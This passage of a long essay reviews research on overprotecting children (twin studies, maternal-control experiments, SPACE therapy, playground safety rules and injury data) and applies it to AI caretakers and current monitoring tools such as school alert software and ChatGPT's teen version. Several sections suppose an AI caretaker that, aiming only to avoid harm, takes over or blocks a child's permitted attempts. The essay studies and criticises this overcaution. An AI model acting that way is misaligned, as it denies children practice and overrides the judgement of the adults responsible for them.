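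The researchers then estimated how much of the control was due to the children's genes. This sounds odd, since the behaviour is the mother's, but a mother may behave differently with a hesitant child than with a bold one. If children's inherited traits influence her, she should treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, who share only about half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest twin model, the heritability A is

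A = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)

where each r is the correlation between how a mother treats one twin and how she treats the other. Eley and colleagues estimated A at 0.63 for maternal control. In this simple model, the correlation would be about 0.32 higher for identical twins than for fraternal ones. The overlap between control and high anxiety was also mostly genetic. They concluded that anxious children had probably drawn the control from their mothers.

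This is a serious problem for treating the correlations as the effect of overprotection, but it doesn't show that the protection was harmless. Suppose a girl inherits a timid temperament and her mother responds by taking over, which makes the girl more timid. The chain starts with the girl's genes, so a twin study could attribute it to genes even though the mother's response made things worse. The observations also covered only one task, with a drawing toy, and a child who is bad at turning the knobs might get more help for that reason alone.

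Other family designs point to influence in both directions. *Associations Between Infant Negative Affect and Parent Anxiety Symptoms are Bidirectional* examined adoptive families, where shared genes cannot explain a resemblance between parent and child, and found that infants' distress and parents' anxiety influenced each other. *The Intergenerational Transmission of Anxiety* compared the children of adult twins. An identical twin is genetically as close to her sister's child as to her own, so if genes alone passed on anxiety, a child would resemble an anxious aunt as much as an anxious mother. The study found evidence that teenagers acquire some anxiety from living with an anxious parent.

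Both studies measured parents' anxiety rather than how much they protected their children. A child might learn fear from a parent's face or conversation even if the parent never stopped her from climbing. An AI caretaker would have no fear of its own to pass on, but it might still make a child fearful by constantly warning her.

An AI caretaker could also repeat the loop between timid children and protective parents. Many systems adapt to the person using them, and one that offered more help whenever a child hesitated would give timid children the most help. If taking over makes children more hesitant, the system would then take over more often. A developer who saw only that anxious children received more help might conclude that the system was working.

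### When adults take over

Experiments can establish cause more directly, because researchers decide what the adults do. In *Do controlling maternal behaviours increase state anxiety in children's responses to a social threat?*, de Wilde and Rapee randomly assigned the mothers of 26 children aged 7 to 13 to be controlling or not while their child practised a speech. The children with controlling mothers were more anxious when they later faced the task alone. But the instructions encouraged mothers to give children a sense of how capable they were, so discouraging remarks, rather than the control itself, may have caused the anxiety.

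Thirlwall and Creswell (2010), in *The impact of maternal control on children's anxious cognitions, behaviours and affect*, tried to separate the two with 24 mothers and their four- and five-year-olds. At home, each child spent ten minutes preparing each of two short talks and gave them in front of a camera. For one talk, the mother watched a training video with instructions to direct the work, sit close and draw or write on the child's paper. For the other, the video instructions were to sit back, let the child come up with ideas and help only when asked. Half of the mothers took the controlling role first. The table gives the average scores.

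| Measure | Mother sat back | Mother took control |
|---|---|---|
| Child's fear before preparing (1 to 5) | 1.80 | 2.14 |
| Child's fear after preparing (1 to 5) | 1.80 | 2.57 |
| Expected performance (1 = a lot better than other children, 5 = a lot worse) | 1.45 | 2.43 |
| Anxious behaviours during the talk | 2.55 | 2.70 |
| Child's own verdict afterwards (same scale as expected performance) | 1.70 | 1.71 |

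The children expected to do worse and were more afraid when their mothers had taken control. Some of the difference in fear existed before the mothers did anything, but it more than doubled during the preparation. Observers saw little overall difference in how anxiously the children behaved. However, children whose mothers had described them as more anxious behaved more anxiously after being controlled, while the others behaved slightly less anxiously. Mothers were also a little more negative when they took control, but adjusting for this didn't remove the effects.

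The last row may be the most useful for designing an AI caretaker. After the talk, the children rated themselves equally well however their mothers had behaved. Thirlwall and Creswell suggest that getting through the talk on their own restored the children's confidence. If so, a bossy adult does little damage as long as the child still gets to try unassisted. A caretaker that gave the girl too much advice before a climb would leave her the same chance to recover if it then let her climb, but not if it lifted her to the top. However, the study was small, and its ten-minute sessions can't show the effects of years of control.

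In *Children Persist Less When Adults Take Over* (2021), Julia Leonard and colleagues gave four- and five-year-olds a hard puzzle. When an adult stepped in and solved it, the children persisted less at a later task than when the adult taught them how to solve it. No child got hurt in either condition, so the result supports the weak form of the claim about minor harm, that practice matters even without pain. However, the experiment measured persistence only a short time later.

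A later study suggests why parents take over. *Parents take over less when they think their young child is learning* surveyed 77 parents of four- and five-year-olds, who said they took over less on tasks they thought taught their child more. These tasks were more often academic. A father might let his daughter struggle with a sum but put her shoes on for her, because he sees the shoes as a chore. An AI caretaker whose only objective was to avoid harm would take over every task, because it would count the child's frustration but not what she learned from it.

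### Treatments that hand back control

If protection helps to keep children anxious, withdrawing it should help them recover. Eli Lebowitz, a psychologist at the Yale Child Study Center, developed a treatment based on this principle called Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions (SPACE). It targets "accommodation", the things parents do to spare an anxious child distress, such as speaking for her in shops or sleeping in her room. Therapists teach parents to accommodate less and to tell the child that they know she is afraid and are confident she can cope.

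In a 2020 trial, Lebowitz and colleagues randomly assigned 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders to SPACE, which only their parents attended, or to cognitive behavioural therapy, in which the children worked directly with a therapist. Both groups improved about as much. This is the best evidence that changing how parents behave can reduce a child's anxiety. It isn't evidence that parents caused the disorders, because a treatment can work by changing something that sustains a problem but didn't start it. The trial also had no untreated group, so it didn't measure how many children would have recovered without treatment.

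SPACE also has parents support their child as they withdraw protection. They decide in advance what to change, and they still comfort her when they stop answering her anxious questions. An AI caretaker that simply stopped helping a frightened child would leave out this support. The squirrel monkeys that coped with separation while their mothers stayed with them still benefited, which fits this idea.

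Camilo Ortiz and Matthew Fastman (2024) tested a treatment closer to what Skenazy recommends, in which anxious children chose age-appropriate challenges and did them without their parents. The children's anxiety fell. The study involved only a handful of children and staggered the start of treatment so that each child's earlier anxiety served as the comparison. That is a reasonable way to try out a new idea, but it can't rule out high expectations or a chance run of good weeks as explanations for the improvement. The result fits the theory that adventurous play reduces anxiety by teaching children that they can cope.

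A wider range of programmes aimed mainly at parents has had small effects on anxiety and very small effects on depression, measured at least six months later. These programmes teach parents many things besides being less protective, so their results don't isolate the effect of that change. But they give no reason to expect that healthy children would become much calmer if an AI caretaker intervened a little less.

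### What close supervision prevents

The case for watching children closely is strongest for preventing injuries. Barbara Morrongiello, a psychologist at the University of Guelph in Canada, has studied how parents supervise young children and how those children get hurt. She and her colleagues described supervision by whether an adult is watching or listening (attention), is within reach (proximity), and keeps this up over time (continuity). In her research on toddlers at home, close supervision and removing hazards tended to go with fewer injuries. Teaching toddlers safety rules did not protect them in the same way.

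We would expect this, given that the new walkers stepped off a 90-centimetre drop while their mothers told them not to. A toddler who can repeat "hot" may still touch the oven. Supervision is most valuable where a child can't learn about the danger safely, as with the infants who walked down a gentle slope into deep water.

Reverse causation also makes these findings harder to interpret. Parents watch reckless children more closely, which can make supervision look less effective than it is. Cautious parents may have safer homes, which can make it look more effective. Even so, an adult within arm's reach of a toddler very likely prevents some falls down the stairs.

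Research on injuries and research on overparenting measure different outcomes. The meta-analyses of overparenting cover anxiety, depression and life satisfaction, but not physical injuries, so a designer can't use them to work out how many injuries a given amount of extra supervision would prevent and how much it would reduce a child's confidence. Age probably matters a great deal. Close supervision can save a two-year-old near a pond from drowning, a danger she couldn't foresee, but it mostly prevents bruises for a confident ten-year-old on a climbing frame.

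### Protection without gaps

Parents can't watch a toddler constantly, because they also have to cook, answer the door and sleep, and a second child divides their attention. An AI system with enough sensors could stay close to a child and watch without interruption throughout the child's waking hours. This would clearly improve safety around hazards such as ponds, where a child can drown while a parent briefly looks away.

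The same persistence could do harm where children get practice because their parents run out of time or energy. A mother who does up her son's coat every morning will eventually be late for work and tell him to do it himself. Accommodation also deprives families of sleep and free time, which gives them a reason to seek treatment. A machine has no such limits and would spare the family this strain, so it could go on ordering for a shy child in cafés until she left home.

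A machine might also be better than a parent at stepping back. Designers could reduce its help on a schedule as the child became more capable, whereas a parent may keep protecting an older child as if she were still five. No one knows whether a child would find constant monitoring by a machine less controlling than hovering by a parent. The difference between young people's and parents' reports suggests that the child's own view of the monitoring might matter.

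The small correlations give little reassurance about a highly protective AI caretaker, because they describe differences among human parents. A correlation of 0.16 means that a young person whose parents are one standard deviation more protective than average is, on average, 0.16 standard deviations more anxious. Suppose an AI caretaker were five standard deviations more protective than the average parent, a made-up figure that few if any families would reach. If protection caused the whole difference in anxiety and the relationship stayed linear, the child would be 0.8 standard deviations more anxious, an increase nearly as large as the rise in American children's anxiety between 1956 and the late 1980s. Both assumptions are doubtful. Much of the correlation probably arises because parents protect anxious children more, and the relationship could flatten at high levels of protection or become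 steeper once a child has almost no chances left to try things without help.

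## Playground safety rules and their reversal

Starting around 1980, several rich countries made their playground safety rules much stricter, and some have since relaxed them. Researchers call this a natural experiment because they can compare outcomes before and after a change that nobody made for research. Ideally, they would have records of children's injuries and risk competence from before the rules were tightened, after they were tightened, and after they were relaxed. The surviving records cover only injuries and lack data needed for the most interesting comparison.

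### How the rules tightened

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) published its first playground handbook in 1981. According to CPSC's *Notice of Availability and Request for Comment* (2024), this was a two-volume set of technical guidance for reducing deaths and injuries. CPSC cut it to one volume in 1991 and has revised it several times since. ASTM International, a private standards body, published a standard for playground surfaces in 1991 and one for equipment in 1993. The handbook isn't a federal regulation, but many state and local governments have written its recommendations into their own rules.

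*Playing it Safe?* (Gill, 2018) describes Britain's path in detail. After some highly publicised accidents, campaigners in the 1970s and 1980s called for stricter standards and softer surfaces. In 1989, the BBC programme *That's Life* dropped china plates onto a studio floor and then onto rubber tiles to show the benefits of soft surfacing. Gill objects that this treated children as fragile and unable to learn from their mistakes. Dropping plates is a reasonable way to illustrate the risk to a skull, but it leaves out that a child may climb differently after a fall.

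Most countries don't legally require playgrounds to meet equipment standards, but many owners have acted as if they did. Ball, Gill and Spiegal (2008), in *Managing Risk in Play Provision*, report that some British owners wrongly thought they had to remove equipment with a drop a few centimetres higher than the standard allowed, even though children had used it for years without trouble. Soft surfacing could take up to 40% of the budget for a new playground, which left less money for things to climb. Canadian standards also limit the height of equipment. Brussoni and colleagues mention complaints that such rules produced "Kit, Fence, Carpet" playgrounds with limited appeal to children.

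Owners also feared lawsuits, probably more than they needed to. Gill reports that New York City's parks department paid $20 million for 577 playground claims over nine years, an average of about $35,000 each. The total was roughly 0.4% of the city's liability payments. In Manchester, council staff told him that payouts were almost unheard of. In 2006, a House of Lords committee found no significant statistical evidence that a "compensation culture" was developing in Britain.

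Even a weak claim can influence an owner, because fighting it may cost more than paying. In a comment on Gill's blog, Rethinking Childhood, a reader described an insurer that paid about £3,000 to a child who got a splinter at an adventure playground, despite the playground's objections. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how settling a claim to save money could make a splinter look like the result of negligence.

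### The turn towards weighing benefits

By 1995, some people in the industry thought the rules had gone too far. Peter Heseltine, an experienced playground inspector with Britain's Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, wrote that playgrounds had become "so monumentally boring" that children would go somewhere more interesting and usually more dangerous.

The Play Safety Forum, a group of British play, safety and regulatory bodies, published an alternative in 2002. In the Play Safety Forum's *Managing risk in play provision*, its members agreed that playgrounds may expose children to the risk of bruises, grazes and sprains, but not to a significant likelihood of permanent disability or life-threatening injury. They would tolerate a risk of serious injury or death only under five conditions:

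- The likelihood is extremely low.
- The danger is clear to users.
- The benefits are obvious.
- Reducing the risk further would remove the benefits.
- There is no reasonably practicable way to manage the risk.

The forum's example is a shallow paddling pool. A child could conceivably drown in it, but the only way to make the water safer would be to have no pool. A loose bolt on a climbing frame fails the test because children can't see the danger and tightening the bolt takes nothing away from the climb.

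The forum also argued that minor injuries have a positive role, because children who get hurt, or see someone else get hurt, learn the consequences of their choices. This is close to the strong form of the claim about minor harm, and the forum cited no experiment to support it. The policy doesn't depend on this argument, because an owner can accept grazes as a risk of climbing without believing that they teach children anything. And if children learn from seeing others get hurt, each child may not need to be hurt herself.

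Official bodies gradually adopted the forum's approach. The 2008 version of the European equipment standard acknowledged that some exposure to risk may benefit children, and Britain began to accept grass as a landing surface for falls of up to 1.5 metres, subject to a risk assessment. In 2012, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, issued a joint statement with the forum. According to HSE's *Children's play and leisure*, play providers should aim "not to eliminate risk" but to balance it against the benefits. HSE still endorsed the statement when it updated the page in June 2026.

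On his blog, Gill gives two reasons why HSE, a workplace regulator, took an interest in play. It was tired of being blamed for silly bans, such as those on playing conkers, and its chair, Judith Hackitt, thought children who never learned to deal with risk would be ill-equipped for working life. Gill helped to draft the statement and co-wrote the 2008 guide with Ball and Spiegal, so he knows the history well but isn't a neutral judge of its success.

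*Risky Play and Children's Safety*, a paper by injury researchers, likewise proposed keeping children "as safe as necessary" instead of "as safe as possible". Courts also sometimes considered the benefits of risky activities. In *Tomlinson v Congleton Borough Council*, Lord Hoffmann held that reasonable care depends on the likelihood and seriousness of injury, the social value of the activity, and the cost of precautions. In 2015, a British Columbia court rejected a claim on behalf of a child who had fallen from playground equipment during a chasing game, and discussed the benefits of managed risk in its judgment.

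The approach became an international standard in 2023. ISO's *Benefit-risk assessment for sports and recreational facilities, activities and equipment* (2023) sets out methods for assessing benefits together with risks and gives examples of injury thresholds. The Play Safety Forum supported the drafting, and PlayBoard (2023), Northern Ireland's play organisation, contrasted the standard with approaches that focus solely on reducing risk. Australia adopted the standard unchanged that December (Standards Australia, 2023).

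The Canadian Paediatric Society's 2024 statement, by Beaulieu and Beno, brought the same reasoning to doctors. It encourages them to consider outdoor risky play one way to help prevent and manage obesity, anxiety and behavioural problems. *Risky Play Is Not a Dirty Word* (2025) credits the statement with helping to open a worldwide discussion, though British organisations had made much the same case 22 years earlier.

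The United States has changed less. Gill found at best modest evidence of a shift, although a proposal to tighten the American surfacing standard failed in 2015. CPSC released a draft revision of its handbook in 2024 and announced the final version in its *Notice of Availability* (2025). The draft recommended "graduated challenges" that children can perceive and choose to undertake, which is close to the definition of risk used here. Several of its changes concerned dangers that children are unlikely to foresee, such as ropes and helmet straps that can strangle them, heavy swinging parts, and sliding down on an adult's lap.

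The countries that relaxed their rules still tried to prevent serious harm. HSE still expects owners to control the most serious risks and those that users can't foresee, and it doesn't rule out prosecution for the worst failures. The Cutsyke Play Forest, a climbing structure in West Yorkshire, lets children climb to platforms four metres above the ground with little chance of falling that far. The European standard limits falls to three metres. Nets around most of the platforms keep possible falls below that limit, and barriers 1.3 metres high guard the places without nets. An independent inspector also checked that the structure was sound and had no unexpected protrusions.

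### What the injury records show

Ball and colleagues estimate that a British child under 15 had about a 1 in 200 chance each year of going to a hospital emergency department after an accident on playground equipment. The chance after an accident at home was about 1 in 10, but children spend far more time at home, so the risk per hour was about the same in both places.

Playgrounds also compare well with sport. Per hour, rugby caused about 50 times as many injuries, and football, cricket, tennis and running were also riskier than playgrounds, while swimming and fishing were safer. Ball's chart of these rates has a scale that ends at 300 hospital visits per 100,000 hours. If rugby's rate was no higher than that, the playground rate was at most about

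300 / 50 = 6 visits per 100,000 hours

At that rate, a child who spent two hours a day at a playground would need hospital treatment about once in 23 years. Dodd and Lester's figure for active leisure in general is higher, equivalent to 15 to 17 medically treated injuries per 100,000 hours. But an hour at a playground may include only a few minutes on the climbing frame, so the risk per hour of climbing could be well above the average.

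Playground deaths are very rare. The Play Safety Forum put them at about one every three or four years in Britain, compared with more than 100 child pedestrians killed every year. For the United States, *Playground Injuries*, a fact sheet from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, counts 147 deaths of children aged 14 and under between 1990 and 2000. Strangulation caused 82 of them, and falls to the playground surface caused 31. Seventy per cent of the deaths happened on home playgrounds, where public safety rules have less influence.

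An AI caretaker that could reliably spot a cord around a child's neck or a head stuck between two bars could address the most common cause of playground deaths without stopping anyone from climbing. Brussoni and colleagues report that head entrapment and strangulation used to be the main causes of these deaths but have become extremely rare, and they treat this as an example of what standards can achieve.

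Non-fatal injuries can still be serious. *School Playground Surfacing and Arm Fractures in Children* (Howard, Macarthur and colleagues, 2009) cites an American study in which playground injuries were more severe, and more often led to a hospital stay, than those from any other cause except transport. The rate of hospital treatment per hour of playground use is low, but the children who need it are often badly hurt.

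Gill reports between 50,000 and 70,000 hospital visits a year for playground injuries in Britain from 1988 to 2002, with no significant trend, although owners spent heavily on surfaces and new equipment and removed structures that didn't meet the standards. We might expect visits to have fallen if stricter rules had made playgrounds much safer. The American total has also changed little. CPSC (2008) put it at about 200,000 injured children a year, and the agency's estimate for 2021 to 2023 was about 190,000 injuries a year.

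These totals are weak evidence that the rules failed. If new playgrounds attracted more children, injuries per hour of play could have fallen while the total stayed the same. The types of injury can also change without much effect on the total. A surface that prevented every fractured skull but no broken arms would barely reduce the number of hospital visits, but it would still be well worth having. According to CPSC's *Voluntary Standards*, deaths from moving swings became rare in the United States, while injuries from falls off climbing equipment increased after 1998.

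Injury records are least helpful for the period after the rules were relaxed. Britain, where the reversal was clearest, stopped collecting national data on playground injuries in 2003, a year after the Play Safety Forum published its statement, so it has no comparable figures for the years that followed. The United States kept collecting data but hardly relaxed its rules.

The broader argument against strict rules is also untested. Critics claim that dull playgrounds send children to more dangerous places, or leave them less able to look after themselves. The Danish designer Helle Nebelong, whom Gill quotes, objects to evenly spaced rungs because a child who climbs them doesn't have to concentrate on her feet and learns nothing about uneven ground. Her claim fits the theory of calibration, and researchers could test it by having children practise on regular or irregular rungs and then comparing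 them on rocks. They couldn't test it with national injury totals, and Gill concedes that the side effects of safety measures would be hard to demonstrate.

### Whether safer equipment prevented injuries

Local comparisons are more informative than national totals. *Healthy urban environments for children and young people* reviews a study by Davidson and colleagues of a New York health district that renovated its parks and playgrounds as part of an injury-prevention programme. Annual injury rates among children aged 5 to 16 were 26% lower from 1989 to 1991 than from 1983 to 1988. Rates didn't fall significantly among younger children, whom the programme didn't target, so a general improvement in safety is a less likely explanation. But the district wasn't chosen at random, and the programme may have included more than playground renovations.

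In Toronto, schools replaced climbing frames and other equipment that didn't meet a new Canadian standard. A 2005 study led by Andrew Howard, a surgeon at the city's Hospital for Sick Children, is often cited as evidence that this reduced injuries. But Brussoni and colleagues, summarizing what appears to be the same study, report that injuries tended to fall at schools that replaced equipment and rise at schools that didn't, and that neither trend was statistically significant.

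The schools that replaced equipment had also already had more injuries than the others. This could have exaggerated the benefit through regression to the mean, because a school with an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, even if it changes nothing. Still, a 2018 systematic review, which Gill cites, found some evidence that lower equipment and better surfaces reduce injuries, although the studies it covered were not of high quality.

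The evidence on playground surfaces varies by material and type of injury. Howard and colleagues randomly assigned Toronto schools to have sand or wood fibre under their equipment, and found fewer arm fractures from falls onto sand. Both are softer than asphalt, so playground owners can't assume that all soft surfaces protect children equally well.

Rubber is more controversial. Ball and colleagues cite biomechanical research suggesting that rubber surfaces may make some injuries more likely, including long-bone fractures, and that loose materials may make them less likely. Other research suggests that having no impact-absorbing surface may increase head injuries. They call the evidence inconclusive. The disagreement is less surprising given that designers mainly try to prevent severe head injuries. CPSC defines a surface's "critical height" as the fall height below which a life-threatening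 head injury would not be expected. A surface can therefore protect against these injuries without preventing a broken arm.

Children and adults may also take less care when a playground is safer. Gill suggests that children on soft surfaces may climb less carefully because they expect a fall not to hurt, and that their parents may watch them less. Ball and colleagues give the example of protective caps on medicine bottles, which reduced the number of children admitted to hospital after swallowing medicine. Some parents trusted the caps so much that they left whole medicine cabinets unsecured, which offset some of the benefit, but the caps were still worth having. An AI caretaker could make parents much less careful than the caps did, since a parent who trusts it to watch a toddler near a pond has a reason to stop watching altogether.

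### A risk-benefit assessment of a climbing tree

Ball and colleagues set out the risk-benefit assessment procedure as a list of questions that owners answer in words. Their main example is an imaginary city, Townchester, that has to decide whether children may climb the trees in its parks. The South Australian Department for Education's *Outdoor learning areas* (2025) has a similar example for a preschool. A primary school with a large tree in its yard could combine the two examples as follows.

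1. The staff write down the benefits. Climbing is fun, builds strength and coordination, and gives children practice at working out how to get up and down. The staff also consider whether children who can't climb this tree would climb something worse.
2. They look for hazards to remove. A tree specialist checks for rotten branches, and the staff clear away broken glass and anything else that a climber might not notice.
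3. They list the risks to keep. Children will still be able to fall, and some will probably get grazes or, occasionally, a broken arm.
4. They choose controls that leave the climbing intact. The South Australian preschool puts bark chips 30 centimetres deep, or impact mats, under the climbing branches. It marks suitable trees with a green ribbon and writes the climbing rules with the children.
5. They compare the options, including a ban, and record a decision with reasons. Townchester allows climbing because its officials judge that the benefits outweigh the risks. They also expect that enforcing a ban would annoy children and only partly work.
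6. They set a date for review. Townchester monitors the trees at different times of year and reconsiders after a year, or sooner if the situation changes.

Townchester's inspectors find some obviously weak branches, but the city leaves them on the trees because its officials worry that cutting them off would suggest the trees are now safe for intensive climbing and attract more children. This may be reasonable in a large park where children can learn to test a branch before trusting it. The case for cutting off weak branches is stronger at a school for young children, who may not recognise them.

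Ball and colleagues advise against adding up scores for risks and benefits. They argue that a broken arm and a gain in confidence are too different to compare on one scale, and that two assessors would give very different numbers. South Australia's Department for Education compromises by rating the risk with a matrix of likelihood and consequences but describing the learning benefits in words. In an earlier version of its guide, *Outdoor learning areas* (2015), tree climbing starts with a "moderate" rating, and staff consider only two of four trees suitable.

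The procedure leaves the weighing to whoever completes the form, so an anxious head teacher could use it to ban climbing. Gill believes it has made a real difference in Britain and describes several adventurous playgrounds that relied on it, but he says it is arguably not yet the norm and has had only a modest effect on school playgrounds. His examples can't show whether children at those playgrounds got hurt less or learned more. The school trials of riskier play tested changes to playgrounds rather than this way of making decisions.

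The part most relevant to an AI caretaker may be what Ball and colleagues call "dynamic" risk-benefit assessment, in which adults watch children play and intervene minute by minute. Ball and colleagues want this to follow from an agreed policy, a written assessment and regular inspections. A caretaker whose only objective was to avoid harm would have to decide whether climbing was acceptable each time a child reached for a branch. If the school had already decided to allow climbing, the caretaker could leave ordinary climbing alone and watch for hazards the decision didn't cover, such as a branch that had cracked overnight or a child still wearing a bicycle helmet.

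### Why the rules drifted towards removing all risk

Few people set out to abolish adventurous play. Ball attributes its decline to the drawbacks of risk being easier to see than the benefits. Accidents, lawsuits and bad publicity are, in his phrase, "all too real", while benefits such as learning to cope with danger or staying away from somewhere worse are hard to measure and partly a matter of belief.

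Imagine that 200 children use a tall climbing frame and one of them breaks an arm. Everyone knows who got hurt, where and when. If the school then removes the frame, the other 199 lose that climbing practice, but nobody can say how much each of them has lost. If one of them misjudges a climb and falls from a wall three years later, nobody will connect the fall to the frame's removal.

A simple model shows how this could push a sensible manager towards zero risk. Let r be the amount of risk that a playground allows, B(r) the benefit to children and H(r) the harm from injuries, in whatever common unit the manager can defend. A manager who could see both would choose r to maximise

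B(r) − H(r)

But a manager whose employers, insurers and local newspaper react only to injuries will try to minimise harm, H(r). If harm always increases with risk, the manager's best choice is then r = 0, however large the benefits are. Even a manager who is neither timid nor ignorant has this incentive, because they are held responsible for injuries but not for lost benefits.

Rules can also tighten step by step. An accident leads people to demand a new precaution, and a year without accidents seems to prove that it works. No similar event prompts anyone to remove it. Conventional risk assessment adds to the pressure because it comes from workplaces such as factories, where a wobbly bridge is a fault. On a playground, the bridge may be the reason children come. Gill also points out that manufacturers and safety businesses dominate the committees that write equipment standards. They have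 relevant expertise, but some also have a commercial interest in the products the standards cover.

Playground owners may end up protecting themselves more than the children. Gill calls this "secondary risk management", in which organisations put their effort into showing that they followed the correct procedures. Some councils have resisted. Gill describes on his blog how Wolverhampton council covers the first £250,000 of a claim itself, so its insurers rarely get involved. It also contests claims when its officers think the council isn't liable.

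In 2005, Britain's Institute of Sport and Recreation Management took lost learning into account when it rejected calls for every child in a public pool to have one-to-one adult supervision. According to Ball and colleagues, the institute thought the requirement would give fewer children the chance to learn to swim, so more people might drown later. It could compare the possible drownings that supervision would prevent with those that might result from fewer people learning to swim. Climbing has no such obvious comparison, because nobody has shown how many later injuries an hour of practice prevents.

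The developer of an AI caretaker would face the same imbalance, possibly in a worse form. The system might record each injury on video, including the seconds in which it could have acted. When it stopped a child from climbing, it would record a success, even if she would have reached the top safely. A company that adjusted its software after every injury could repeat decades of playground history within a few months, whether or not a court held it liable. The company would at least have to count the unassisted attempts its system had prevented to see what children were losing.

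## AI systems that watch over children now

Most AI systems that look after children in late 2026 can only warn someone. Cameras, trackers and school software alert adults, and chatbots can also refuse or redirect a request. Robots that physically hold a child back are still mostly a future possibility. But even a system that only sends alerts can deprive a child of the chance to try something without help, because an adult may step in.

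| System | What it detects | What it does | How it could end an unassisted attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby monitor or nursery camera | Crying, movement, sometimes pulse and blood oxygen | Alerts a parent | The parent arrives before the baby settles herself |
| Location tracker | Where a child is, and when she leaves a chosen area | Alerts a parent | The parent phones before she finds her own way |
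| School monitoring software | Signs of self-harm or violence in what pupils write | Alerts staff | Staff step into a quarrel that pupils could settle |
| Chatbot with restrictions for minors | Apparent age, risky topics, homework shortcuts | Refuses, redirects, sometimes alerts a parent | The chatbot handles a problem that the child could manage |
| Companion or childcare robot | Faces, voices, sometimes location | Talks, entertains, sometimes alerts | A future model could restrain her |

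### Alerts to adults

Some baby monitors track an infant's pulse and blood oxygen through a wearable sensor. In 2018, the American paediatrician Christopher Bonafide and colleagues tested two of them on infants in hospital. One detected low oxygen levels inconsistently. The other never detected them, and it sometimes displayed a low pulse when the infant's pulse was normal. Newer devices may do better. In its 2022 advice on safe sleep, the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended against relying on home monitors to reduce the risk of sudden infant death, and worried that they could make parents complacent.

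A monitor can't interrupt much practice while an infant is asleep. Location trackers, which are used with older children, matter more, and their effect depends on the parents. A mother who can see where her son is may let him walk home alone for the first time, or she may phone him as soon as he takes a wrong turn. Researchers could give trackers to a random half of the families considering a first solo walk, then count the walks and the phone calls.

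School software has a clearer record of false alarms. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that a program called Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and more than 200 of these false alarms came from homework.

The effect of a false alarm depends on what adults do next. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI weapons detector at a Baltimore-area high school that flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun. Armed police arrived and handcuffed the student, because the school's procedure didn't require a person to confirm the detection first.

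Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and AI. The collection can't show how often such systems fail, because it omits successes and unreported failures. Like injury records, it would also miss most overprotection, because the news covers events like a wrongful handcuffing but not a teacher breaking up an argument that two pupils were about to settle.

Many false alarms are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, point out that children routinely say things like "my dad yelled at me", so a detector sensitive enough to catch real abuse would also flag thousands of ordinary complaints. Let p be the share of messages that reveal real danger, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless messages that it flags by mistake. The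 share of alerts that are correct is

sp / [sp + f(1 − p)]

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one message in 1,000 reveals danger, and the detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In 100,000 messages, it would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise 1,998 false alarms, so about 4% of its alerts would be correct. Preventing serious harm may justify that many false alarms. But if designers extended the detector to teasing and hurt feelings, it would send far more alerts, and many would bring an adult into something a child was already managing.

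### Monitoring apps and teenagers' own coping

Parents can also install apps that block websites or let them read a teenager's messages. Arup Kumar Ghosh and colleagues (2018) surveyed 215 parents and their teenagers and found that more parental control was associated with more online risks. This doesn't show that the apps increase the risks, because parents were more likely to monitor teenagers who had already run into trouble online, just as they tend to protect children who are already anxious.

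Young people often dislike parental-control apps. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which 76% of children's reviews of these apps gave one star. Children who resent an app are probably the most likely to review it, so the figure is weak evidence of how a typical child feels.

A diary study by Pamela Wisniewski and colleagues (2016) looked more directly at how teenagers cope. For two months, 68 teenagers reported weekly on their experiences online and described 207 risky events, including harassment and sexual solicitations. The researchers concluded that the milder events could help teenagers learn to set boundaries, resolve conflicts and empathise with others. This fits the weak form of the claim about minor harm, that preventing all of it would also prevent useful practice. However, the study had no comparison group of teenagers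 shielded by an app, so it can't show that shielded teenagers would cope worse later.

### Chatbots with restrictions for minors

A chatbot can intervene more directly than a monitor because it takes part in the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that the company launched in August. OpenAI automatically moves users to this version if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The teen version applies stricter rules to topics such as self-harm, eating disorders and dangerous activities, and it reminds teenagers to take breaks. In a limited set of high-risk situations, it also notifies parents who have linked their accounts.

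OpenAI designed ChatGPT to preserve some difficulty in schoolwork. If a teenager seems to be using it to get out of an assignment, it steers her to Study Mode, which asks guiding questions instead of just giving the answer. Trials of AI tutoring are needed to test whether students learn more this way. OpenAI reported promising early gains in student performance, but its announcement did not include error rates for the age estimates or the alerts to parents.

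In another test, from 2025, the best available moderation system missed roughly one in three risky conversations between young people and chatbots. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) cites this test in its review of 100 studies of young people and AI. Researchers had only proposed protections against most of the risks in the review. They had built few protections and evaluated even fewer, and the evaluations often measured technical performance instead of whether children came to less harm.

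In August 2026, Egal and Taskin sent five invented messages to six public chatbots. In one, a child asking for homework help mentioned violence at home in passing. None of the 30 replies contained an open follow-up question of the sort that specialists in interviewing children recommend. But all six chatbots recognised the harm when a child described a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret. Chatbots can therefore miss hints of serious harm, even though the case for stepping in is strongest when the harm is serious.

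Adults disagree about how much a chatbot should report to parents. In their main study, Yu and colleagues showed excerpts from young people's conversations on Character.ai, a platform where users talk to AI characters, to eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology. Parents tended to see high risk in a single mention of a worrying subject, and many wanted alerts about sex, drugs or bullying. One wanted to be told "even if it's the most minor conversation". Experts looked for patterns over time and generally wanted to alert parents only in a crisis, because they thought teenagers who felt watched would stop confiding.

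The parents were more protective, but five of them were among the twelve people interviewed who accepted romantic role play with a chatbot, within limits, as practice for real relationships. Some parents may want to know about their children's mistakes without wanting to prevent all of them. An app that alerts parents at the first sign of trouble makes it harder for them to let mistakes happen, because few parents can read such an alert and do nothing.

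### Robots, from nannies to talking toys

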